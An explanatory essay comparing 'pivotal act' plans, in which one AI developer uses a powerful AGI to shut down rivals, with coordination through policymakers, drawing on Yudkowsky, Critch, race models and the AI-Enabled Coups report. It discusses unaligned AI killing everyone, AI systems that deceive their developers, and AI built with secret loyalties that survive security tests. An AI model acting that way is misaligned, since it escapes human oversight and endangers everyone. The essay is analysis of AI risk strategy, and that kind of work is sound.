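# Pivotal acts and coordination with policymakers: two strategies for preventing dangerous AI

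## The problem both strategies try to solve

In writing on AI risk, a pivotal act is one large action by a single actor that is enough to move humanity off a path to AI catastrophe. The term usually refers to the first developer to control a very powerful AI system using it to shut down every other project that might build a dangerous one. The rival strategy relies on policymakers. A developer shows influential outsiders what its systems can do, and once convinced, they regulate the whole field. Supporters of the two strategies disagree sharply about what to do but have nearly the same view of the danger.

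The danger comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people at most intellectual work, and from superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. In late 2026, the leading AI systems write text, produce images and reason through problems in mathematics and science. The biggest AI companies, including OpenAI, now aim to build AGI. They are called frontier developers because they train the most capable AI models of their day.

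### Two premises that both sides accept

Both sides hold that AGI could cause human extinction if it is not aligned. An aligned AI system reliably does what its developers intend, even when it is powerful enough to do otherwise. For example, an aligned system asked to cut a company's electricity bill looks for waste and does not break into the utility's billing computer, even if it easily could.

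The argument that AI would cause human extinction doesn't assume that the AI hates anyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* reasons that people could threaten whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, and that they use up and are made of material the system could put to other ends. Killing everyone would therefore serve most goals that give no weight to human welfare, if there were an easy and reliable way to do it.

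Engineers normally get a new technology right by learning from their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known defender of pivotal acts, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this won't work with a sufficiently powerful unaligned system, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone. Experiments on weaker systems help only so far, because some problems may not appear until a system is already dangerous. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out some world-changing piece of engineering with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing over a billion people. When he calls alignment hard, he means that the methods of 2022 were not on course to meet even this low standard.

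Many people reject this premise. Some expect AI systems to stay numerous and modular, each a little stronger than the last, so that making them safe will be an ordinary engineering problem, as it is with cars. If they are right, neither strategy is much needed.

The other premise is that one careful developer is not enough if others keep building. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates this with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, with red for the kind one hopes for and black for the kind that ends in disaster. The dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops it. Dealing any number of ordinary products still leaves the aces in the deck.

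A safe system that is too weak to affect other projects does not reduce the danger they pose. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe to own but does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

The number of possible builders also grows with time. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. GPUs, the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing them, so later builders need a smaller share of the world's computing power. These figures are his judgement rather than measurements, and the general trend is easier to accept than the exact numbers. He argues that if every large player held back, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

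A toy calculation shows why this is a problem about the last and least careful builder. Suppose that $n$ projects each build an AGI, that project $i$ has a chance $s_i$ of getting it right, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is then

$$S = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_n.$$

With ten projects at 95% each, $S$ is about 60%. If one of the ten is careless and has only a 50% chance, $S$ falls to about 32%. If the most careful project then works very hard on alignment and raises its own chance from 95% to 99.9%, $S$ rises only to about 33%. Since no $s_i$ is above 1, the product can't exceed its smallest factor. The world is therefore at best as safe as its least careful project, and adding more projects can't raise $S$.

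The formula holds only if the first safe AGI has no effect on the projects behind it. A pivotal act is an attempt to use the first AGI to prevent those projects, which would remove their factors from the product. Regulation would remove some of the factors and raise others, preferably before anyone has built an AGI. A safe AGI might also make later failures less damaging, for example by improving computer security, but only if defence keeps up with attack. People who accept the premise mostly doubt that it would.

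Andrew Critch, the AI researcher who wrote the best-known criticism of pivotal acts in 2022, accepts both premises with one amendment. The usual wording is that disaster follows if the group that builds the first safe AGI allows other projects to keep running. Critch would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". This small edit underlies much of the later disagreement, because the usual wording makes stopping the other projects look like the first group's job, while under Critch's it could be the job of a legislature, a group of states, or the companies together.

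### Where the term comes from

The idea that a leader in AI might use its lead to stop everyone else is older than the phrase "pivotal act" and appears in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain. The agency could be a dictator, but a democratic world republic would also qualify, and so might a moral code that spread to everyone and enforced itself. All of these would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races.

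Bostrom also wrote that a singleton could form if an agency gained a decisive lead from a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to keep others from catching up. He warned that if a singleton went bad, there would be no other states to outcompete it, invade it or take in people who wanted to leave, as there are with an ordinary state. Trying to create one by force would also be risky if the opponents had significant power of their own. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called this kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and defined it as an advantage large enough for complete world domination.

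A pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's sense, is more limited than domination, though a developer might need a similar amount of power to carry it out. The Arbital entry, which dates from 2015, originally covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, for good or ill, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe was a "pivotal event". This caused confusion, because the question "what is the easiest pivotal act?" has a very different answer if it includes ways of destroying the world, which look a lot easier. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor narrowed the definition to beneficial actions. Arbital now uses "existential catastrophe" for the harmful events.

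The entry reserves the term "pivotal" for very large changes. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, while one that changes the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. The threshold is strict because people looking for grants are tempted to argue that almost any project helps with AI risk by some indirect path. Curing cancer does not count as pivotal. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case, which slightly complicates using the definition against the policymakers' route, since the most ambitious version of that route would lead roughly there.

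Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", but some of the entry's own examples are peaceful. In one that requires no interference with rivals' property, an AI system scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They could then do a century of alignment research in under four days, while their rivals made little progress.

The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says its author first heard people discussing the phrase "pivotal act" in 2020, and that it took off after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The post suggests that most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the entry, and that some now use the phrase for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply points out that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for the time it buys. For example, a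 six-year delay is enough if some other project would secure a good outcome in that time. In the argument between Yudkowsky and Critch, the phrase usually refers to shutting down all other AGI projects.

### Three separate questions

People debating pivotal acts are often arguing at once about whether a large change is needed, who should make it, and whether whoever makes it may use force.

Yudkowsky and Critch agree that a large change is needed. Yudkowsky thinks there are no weak pivotal acts, because preventing every other AGI from coming into existence takes a lot of power, and a system that could do it would be too powerful to be safe just by being weak. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) quotes this argument and calls it correct. He thinks humanity should change course substantially, but he objects to getting the whole change from a single person, institution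 or AI system.

A commenter on the post about the term's meaning did disagree, objecting that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of pivotal acts answered that AGI is a new kind of event, and that one can't tell from a general rule about complex systems when a case is an exception. The commenter then cited nuclear power stations, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. The defender has a point, but the example is still partly relevant. Many layers can add up to a very large change, but the example casts doubt on whether that change has to come as one recognisable event, which is close to Critch's own position.

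Critch and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about who should act. Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for achieving the same result as a pivotal act through many steps by many companies and states. His example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the devices and several states separately installed them in their own territory, even though the finished network might be identical. Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because it can happen piece by piece and is less likely to frighten other laboratories and militaries. He does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination it requires.

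He looks to neutral outsiders to start such a process. These are influential people or bodies with no stake in the developer's success, such as a senator who sits on a technology committee and owns no AI shares.

Whether a plan needs force is a separate question from how many actors carry it out. The fifty researchers running as software are the work of a single actor and need no force, while Critch's immune system involves many actors and, on the face of it, a good deal of force. Yudkowsky asked in a reply how anyone would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused to submit. He complained that a plan can sound gentle because its author has left the frightening parts vague. This seems a fair criticism of the example, which Critch had offered only as a simplified sketch.

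It is less damaging to his wider view, because Critch never ruled out force. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he opposes AGI developers planning to do this themselves. His notion of force is broad. It includes hacking, physical sabotage, and a developer using AGI to flood the media with campaigns against its competitors until they are shut down by law.

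## The plan for one developer to stop all others

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act is that the gentler ways of keeping other people from building a dangerous AGI would all fail. *AGI Ruin* gives the short version of this argument. He gave a longer one in September 2021, when he debated the difficulty of alignment with Richard Ngo in online chats that MIRI later published. Ngo, an AI researcher, took the danger seriously but was much more hopeful, and he repeatedly questioned the steps that a sceptic would doubt.

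### Why persuasion would not be enough

Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI and could still decide not to push it to a dangerous level. The leading developer would need to change the situation within that period.

The leader could try to persuade the other developers to stop, but it would have to persuade all of them. Yudkowsky's example in 2022 was Facebook AI Research, a large laboratory whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety. Even if Facebook were stopped, he expected an eager open-source group to build dangerous AI a year later. He didn't think having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would stop either of them.

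Ngo suggested two routes through governments. In one, states monitor every potential AGI project so well that the US and China can run a joint project without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. In the other, arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger frighten the world's main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky rejected both. Judging by how countries have behaved in the past, he thought that monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, and that anything politically possible would fail once the know-how spread. He also thought that producing arguments compelling enough to move all those leaders would be a form of superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to ask of an AI that one is trying to align.

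Yudkowsky's answer on persuasion is the weaker of the two. Ngo had listed demonstrations and proofs as well as arguments, and letting a minister watch an AI system do something alarming in a fair test is not manipulation. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would have to do the persuading, whereas Critch's alternative relies on people to do it, using the AI's abilities as evidence.

The history of arms control gives some support to each side. In a later chat with Ngo and Carl Shulman, another researcher, Yudkowsky pointed out that countries had signed treaties against biological weapons and that the treaties had failed. Shulman replied that the great powers didn't care much about biological weapons, so those treaties had no provisions for verifying compliance. The nuclear and chemical treaties did have them, and they worked. Shulman said the AI version of the failure would be for states to sign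 a pleasant statement of safety principles and carry on building. Yudkowsky found this extremely plausible.

Ngo expected control to get easier to plan as people learned more about how AGI works. Good nuclear arms control would have been hard to describe before anyone knew how uranium enrichment worked, and limits on computing power seemed much less promising before modern machine learning. He also suggested that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s would have dismissed the actual history of nuclear weapons as wildly optimistic. Yudkowsky partly conceded this but said nuclear weapons had the advantage that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. Ngo agreed that AI would be harder to control, because it is so much more useful.

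If persuasion and treaties both fail, a developer's remaining option is to make it physically impossible for anyone else to build AGI. It can't do that today, because the people it would need to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as it is. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the developer would have to use its own AGI to stop them.

### The claim that no weak system would do

It would be much safer to use an AI too feeble to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky's reason for ruling this out is easier to see with a little notation. Let $H$ be the most that people can achieve without advanced AI, $D$ the level of power at which an unaligned system could kill everyone, and $P$ the power that some pivotal act requires. A weak pivotal act is one for which

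$$H < P < D.$$

If $P$ is below $H$, people could carry out the pivotal act now, without AGI. If $P$ is above $D$, a system that can carry it out is also strong enough to kill everyone, so the developer is relying entirely on having aligned it. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no pivotal weak acts means that no pivotal act has a $P$ between $H$ and $D$.

A single scale of power is a simplification, and Ngo's main objection was that a system might be strong in some ways and weak in others. He imagined an AI that understands the world much better than people do but has little tendency to pursue goals of its own. It would write plans for people to read and carry out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the thinking needed to find a plan that works, and hardly depends on who carries it out. He illustrated this with a one-line program that prints an instruction to Ngo to save the world.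 The program is perfectly safe because coming up with that plan took no thought. A plan that would succeed is hard to find, and a system able to find one has to understand the world, including the people in it, well enough to get around obstacles. He compared this to a program that has learned to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones too, whether or not anyone wanted that.

He conceded that a system that planned only for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer. But anyone could present the real situation to it as a hypothetical, and it would then be as dangerous as the kind of system Ngo wanted to avoid.

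The developer also couldn't practise the act itself. Yudkowsky notes that nobody could make a thousand failed attempts to burn all the world's GPUs, if only because people would notice. The system would have to learn good behaviour on small, safe tasks and then keep to it on a huge, dangerous task it had never attempted.

Yudkowsky told Ngo what would change his mind. If an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could save the world, he would drop every other line of research for it. He would also reconsider if designing nanomachines, or molecule-scale machines, took the same kind of thinking as predicting how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was already predicting protein folding safely, so a successor might then design nanomachines safely. He expected neither condition to hold. The claim about weak acts is therefore a judgement about which tasks need general intelligence, and such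 judgements have a poor record. In the later chat, Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was some evidence that AI was advancing faster, and that a task needed shallower thinking, than he had expected.

The argument for the lower end of the gap looks even weaker. The claim "If people could do it, they could do it now" confuses what people can do with what they have chosen to do so far. A coalition of large states could restrict the supply of AI chips if it wanted to. Yudkowsky's point about equally capable opponents applies well to a small group acting alone, but less well to governments, which can change their minds when they learn something new. He himself later supported an international ban on superintelligence.

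### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example is to build self-replicating nanomachines, release them into the open air, and have them melt every GPU and nothing else. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate roughly how much power a real pivotal act would need, and calls it a mild overestimate of that power. The plan would be harder than necessary, because the machines would have to cope with everything on the Earth's surface without hurting anyone, and the developer would have to align every detail of how they did it. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, but he did not describe it.

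He uses a stand-in partly for political reasons. He thinks every act strong enough to work goes far beyond what politicians, or even most people worried about AI, would accept. When someone is outraged at the idea of burning all GPUs, he can truthfully reply that he doesn't plan to do it.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposed alignment methods, asking whether each could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many proposals fail this test, either because the resulting system clearly couldn't do anything so powerful or because a system that could would no longer be easy to align. But the case for a pivotal act partly depends on there being an easier act than this one, and nobody else can check an act that he keeps to himself.

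A milder example is running fifty researchers as emulations, which are software copies of their brains. In Arbital's account, the developer lets its AI design molecular machinery but forbids it to model human minds in any detail. The AI therefore has to work out how to scan and run a brain without simulating whole human brains as tests. Success would not be enough to save the world, because the sped-up researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. One defender of pivotal acts preferred running thousands of copies, which could monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This would leave most of the world's computers intact, though intervening would presumably still require force.

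Brain emulation is a long way from this. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons of a worm and of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000. A human brain has tens of billions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that human emulation will probably come several years after AGI, rather than several months, because preparing, slicing and scanning a brain takes months, as do the tests on mice. Each emulation would need the computing power of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and would run at up to about five times normal speed.

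These are one writer's estimates, but they allow a rough comparison with the Arbital example. Fifty emulations would cost between about $9 billion and $35 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could probably afford. Speed is a bigger problem. In two years, the longest lead that Yudkowsky allows, researchers running at five times normal speed would do ten years of work, compared with 20,000 years at 10,000 times normal speed, even if the emulations were ready on the first day. The AI in the example might beat these figures easily, as a defender could argue, because it would be a far better engineer than any human. But the developer would then need an AI that can outdo all of human neuroscience and engineering within months. That puts $P$ back above $D$, and the mild example no longer looks much less demanding than the harsh one.

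*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated person would be more or less aligned, simply by being human, but warns that this person would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* considers someone who runs a million times faster than normal and can copy themselves and edit their own brain. That person could probably take enough control of the world to stop dangerous AI without anyone else's help.

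### After the chips are gone

Suppose that the developer uses an aligned AGI to burn every GPU. Chip factories could make more, so this alone would cause only a brief and costly delay. In an online discussion of the example, Yudkowsky wrote that the act would count as pivotal if the nanomachines that burned the GPUs also kept anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Development of AGI would then stop until somebody lifted the restriction.

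Commenters doubted that the restriction would hold. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, people can spread a large calculation over many small computers, and chip designers would learn which chips the nanomachines destroy and design different ones. The developer could respond by destroying more kinds of computer, but companies use computers to run supply chains and nearly everything else, so each extension would do more damage to the economy. One reply was that a developer with such nanomachines could take whatever further steps it needed. This is probably true, but the plan would then no longer be a single act, because the developer would have to inspect the world's chip industry permanently, against the wishes of the governments of the countries where the factories are.

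Missing even one project could leave a large risk. If there are twenty projects and the developer has a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, its chance of stopping them all is only about 36%. In the toy calculation from the previous section, a single remaining project with a 50% chance of getting alignment right limits the world's chance of safety to at most 50%.

The developer would also have to keep governments from undoing its work. Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that if nanomachines could safely find and melt GPUs, it probably wouldn't be much harder to have them melt other things, or to show convincingly that they could. He offered this as a reason the developer might not be arrested, but it also means the developer could disarm any state on Earth. According to *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, every known pivotal act, including the milder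 ones, eventually has to produce a powerful controlling structure. A company that can veto what every country builds, and that no country can overrule, is in effect ruling the world on that subject, even if it never interferes in anything else. It would be close to Bostrom's singleton, with the dangers he described. Defenders can reasonably say that this is still better than extinction, but they then have to defend much more than the destruction of some hardware.

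Another forum writer argued that shutting down every rival might not gain much time, because the people in charge could still feel pressed to launch a more powerful successor quickly. If they hadn't worked out what it should aim for by then, they would be rushing into a second catastrophe after the pivotal act had prevented the first.

### How much intelligence can do quickly

A commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems raised a different objection. In this person's experience, thinking of a solution is less than 1% of the effort of an engineering project, and nearly all the rest goes into finding out why the thing doesn't work and fixing it. Entirely new machines would need custom tools to make them, a factory to hold the tools, and many contractors. Standard electronic components ordered in bulk took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and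 some took over a year during it. Each failed prototype could start the wait again. Eight rounds of redesign at thirteen weeks each would take two years, the full length of Yudkowsky's longest window.

The commenter added that better documents wouldn't solve the problem, because engineers never write down much of what they know. Technicians hand-built the F-1 engines for the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, and each engine had its own undocumented quirks. An AI also couldn't simply take over an existing plant, because even highly automated factories make a fixed set of products and rely on people to feed, adjust and test the machines.

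Cyber sabotage requires no new factories, but it has trouble reaching every rival. The commenter compared it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Two states appear to have been behind Stuxnet, and they knew exactly what equipment they were targeting, yet by the commenter's estimate it destroyed perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to disable every rival, including ones the developer knew little about.

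Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable system would soon stop depending on human infrastructure. He often cites AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also recalls sceptics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, some years before AlphaFold 2 did it. Both examples are good reasons not to assume that a hard problem will stay hard. But AlphaZero could play a huge number of games inside a computer, where each game took little time and the rules were known exactly. Someone building a new kind of machine has to test it in the physical world and wait for parts to arrive. A much better designer would need fewer tries, but nobody knows how many fewer.

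The objection also applies to the disaster that the pivotal act is supposed to prevent. The commenter didn't doubt that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but said that a rogue AI would have to go through the same building stage first. If so, the careful developer has longer than Yudkowsky thinks. The extra time would help the plan, but it would help slower methods such as regulation even more, and the main argument for a pivotal act was that there would be no time for those.

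### Who would control the project

The plan assumes that the developer stays in charge of its AGI. A commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he expected the team to have a major government's backing. Without it, the commenter thought, the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as it acted and use the AGI for something else.

Yudkowsky largely agreed. Even if someone had solved alignment, he could not see a realistic way for the situation to arise in anything like the current world. He doubted that the owners of any big AI laboratory, or its host government, would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The most plausible version he could think of was for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to set up a sealed-off team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

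The commenter didn't think Singapore would be enough. A small country that had just helped destroy a huge amount of other people's property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure, and many larger states would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team. Somebody else replied that Singapore would be a much less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. But that helps only once the machines exist. Building them might take months or years, with billions of dollars of unusual orders and hundreds of employees who might talk. An intelligence agency would have plenty of time to notice, and even a suspicion that a company planned this could make its rivals more dangerous.

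Yudkowsky considers this political problem far less hopeless than alignment, though he admitted he didn't know how to solve it. The commenter worried that someone might one day solve alignment and the world would still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics.

A struggle could also break out inside the project. An AI system that will carry out a pivotal act has to obey an order that most of the world would oppose, so whoever can give it that order can probably give it others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains why this is a new kind of danger. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a very small group could seize power without them.

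They describe three ways this might happen. The head of a government or an army could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty to themselves that survives security tests and takes effect after others have put it to use. Or a few senior people could have sole access to AI better than any human at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking, and could use it to build up their power until nobody could stop them.

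Their report is about coups in general, but a project preparing a pivotal act would fit the last description closely. It would need an AI with several of those abilities, and it would have to restrict access, because rivals and governments would interfere if they knew. Before the act, a board can dismiss a chief executive and a court can stop a company, but afterwards perhaps nobody could take the system away from whoever held it. An executive, a group of engineers or a government official who distrusted the others would therefore want to get control beforehand. Good intentions wouldn't remove this incentive, since each might believe that the others would misuse the system.

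Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. These measures are hard to combine with a secret pivotal act. An outside auditor would probably discover the plan, and every additional party with access could leak or block it.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by building a system that does one task and refuses every other order, much like the restricted AI in Arbital's example. Such a system would be less useful to someone who wanted to seize power. But somebody still has to choose the task, and if the task is to keep the world from building large computer systems, somebody will eventually have to decide when to allow them again.

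## Whether planning a pivotal act makes the race more dangerous

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a forum post from April 2022, Critch argues that merely planning a pivotal act does harm, long before anyone carries it out, because an organisation with such a plan alarms the people around it.

### What the plan does to the people who hold it

Critch first argues that a project planning to shut down all its rivals by force must hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which notice this and stop helping.

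The hostility also spreads within the team. A shared feeling of "us against the world" can unite a small team, but as it grows, its members know each other less well and some leave for other laboratories. They start to suspect that a new employee who doubts the plan might betray it.

If the team eventually controls a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly. They will have waited years to make a difference and will know that competitors may soon be able to stop them or defend themselves. Critch expects this pressure to lead to rash decisions that make a catastrophe more likely.

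*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that a chief executive who hires people willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good has to wonder whether they will do the same to his company, for example by walking out with an AGI on a thumb drive.

These predictions are untested, because nobody has watched a large laboratory try the plan. Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in it. Armies and intelligence agencies recruit loyal people for hostile work, so a laboratory may be able to manage the trouble with staff, but it would lack their legal authority and government backing.

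Critch's remaining prediction is that rival developers would take more risks in order to win the race. Staff change jobs and talk, so rivals would learn that a competitor was prepared to destroy their hardware. They would fear for their property, and for their own safety if the attack went wrong. They would also see that whoever finished first would control the future and get to apply its own theory of alignment. This is the most serious of his claims, because the added risk-taking would make every project more dangerous, including those that rejected pivotal acts.

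### Idea A and Idea B

Critch thinks humanity should have emergency means of destroying computer hardware, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that people could deploy quickly and widely, because disabling hardware is much better than using explosives or brainwashing campaigns. But he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. In the same way, a city's residents might want an armed police force but object to the largest bank raising a private army.

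He also objects to the act itself, because a developer that lets its AGI carry out such an attack, or even design one, is trusting a system that might be deceiving it.

Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded obviously impossible in real life. Another commenter objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and said people favour pivotal acts mainly because they don't expect the United Nations or anyone else to take on the job. This is a fair complaint about Idea A, because someone has to carry it out and Critch's post doesn't say who. But the lack of another candidate doesn't make it less frightening for a developer to take on the job.

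### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of competition to develop the first powerful AI, which can be used to estimate how much fear of a rival might matter.

Each team has a capability $c$, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is a success with probability $s$ and otherwise a disaster.

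A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them, meaning how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the follower can let it win, which is worth $(1 - e)s$ to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which is worth about $s - \Delta$. It will overtake if

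$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader therefore can't go above $\Delta/e$ without losing the race. It has no reason to go below it either, since that would only make its own AI more dangerous. This gives

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right),$$

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues reach. Strictly, there are also riskier equilibria, in which the follower cuts its safety so far that the leader has to cut further too. But the follower never does better by being that reckless, so it is reasonable to set them aside.

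With a lead of 0.2, the outcomes are:

| Enmity $e$ | Leader's safety $s$ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In the row for $e = 0.4$, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better than the $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.5, both options would be worth 0.3 and the follower would no longer gain by overtaking.

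A plan for a pivotal act would presumably raise $e$, because the winner would destroy the loser's computers instead of just selling its own products and leaving the loser in business. If this moved $e$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50%, even though neither team had become worse at alignment.

The leading team's lead matters as much as the enmity. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams averages 67% at $e = 1$ and 42% at $e = 0.5$. With five teams, the averages rise to 83% and 67%, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A secret plan to shut down every other team would make all of these harder.

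### One risk or two

The race model assumes that the first success ends the race, but a pivotal act may be what ends it. *Claim*, an informal forum note, argues that this is what makes racing attractive. In the note, two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. A project that accelerates causes a catastrophe with probability $p$. Each developer values a catastrophe at $-1$, its own success at $u_1$, and its rival's success at a smaller amount $u_2$.

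If the first developer to succeed can stop all other projects, the world takes the risk only once, even when two developers race. A developer whose rival is already racing therefore adds no danger by joining, and it gains a chance of winning. Both racing is then always an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer would do better by changing its choice alone, even if each barely minds the other's success.

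Without a pivotal act, each project brings its own risk. Joining the race is then worthwhile only if

$$p < \frac{u_1 - u_2}{u_1 + u_2 + 2}.$$

With $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0.8$, the right-hand side is about 5%. If the risk is higher, a developer would rather let its rival go alone. The note's author warns that they did not check the results carefully, but this condition follows from the payoffs.

The same game also gives a reason to favor pivotal acts. At a risk of 3%, both developers race whether or not the winner can stop the loser, but the total chance of catastrophe is 3% if it can and nearly 6% if it can't. The game treats $p$ as fixed, so it leaves out the corner-cutting central to the race model. Together, the two models suggest that a pivotal act could make a race safer by ending it early, but that expecting one draws more developers in and makes them less careful.

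### What these models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also caps enmity at $e = 1$, so it doesn't cover a team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and it includes no government that could step in.

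The most important assumption for this debate is that a team can always achieve complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. Yudkowsky thinks that even a careful, unhurried team would probably fail. If he is right, friendlier relations between teams would remove only the danger that comes from haste.

The result can change when the developers respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen.

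*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a simpler game, where each of two players must be either always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk from unsafe play is below about 51%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and between those figures both outcomes are equilibria. The exact figures depend on the game's payoffs, but they suggest that a developer's view of the danger matters as well as its feelings about its rivals. A pivotal act would probably look most threatening to a developer that saw little danger in AI, since that developer would see it as an unjustified attack.

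Models of the race give different results on whether secrecy makes it safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Their result seems more relevant to a pivotal act, because a project preparing one would know its own capabilities and have strong reasons to hide them. Rivals who suspected this would find it risky to slow down.

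### How fear of DeepMind helped to create OpenAI

There is some evidence that fear of one party controlling AGI can speed up a race. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and provided most of its early money. In 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against the company, he testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which owned DeepMind. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

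He was blunter in his private emails. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes one from 2016, in which he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

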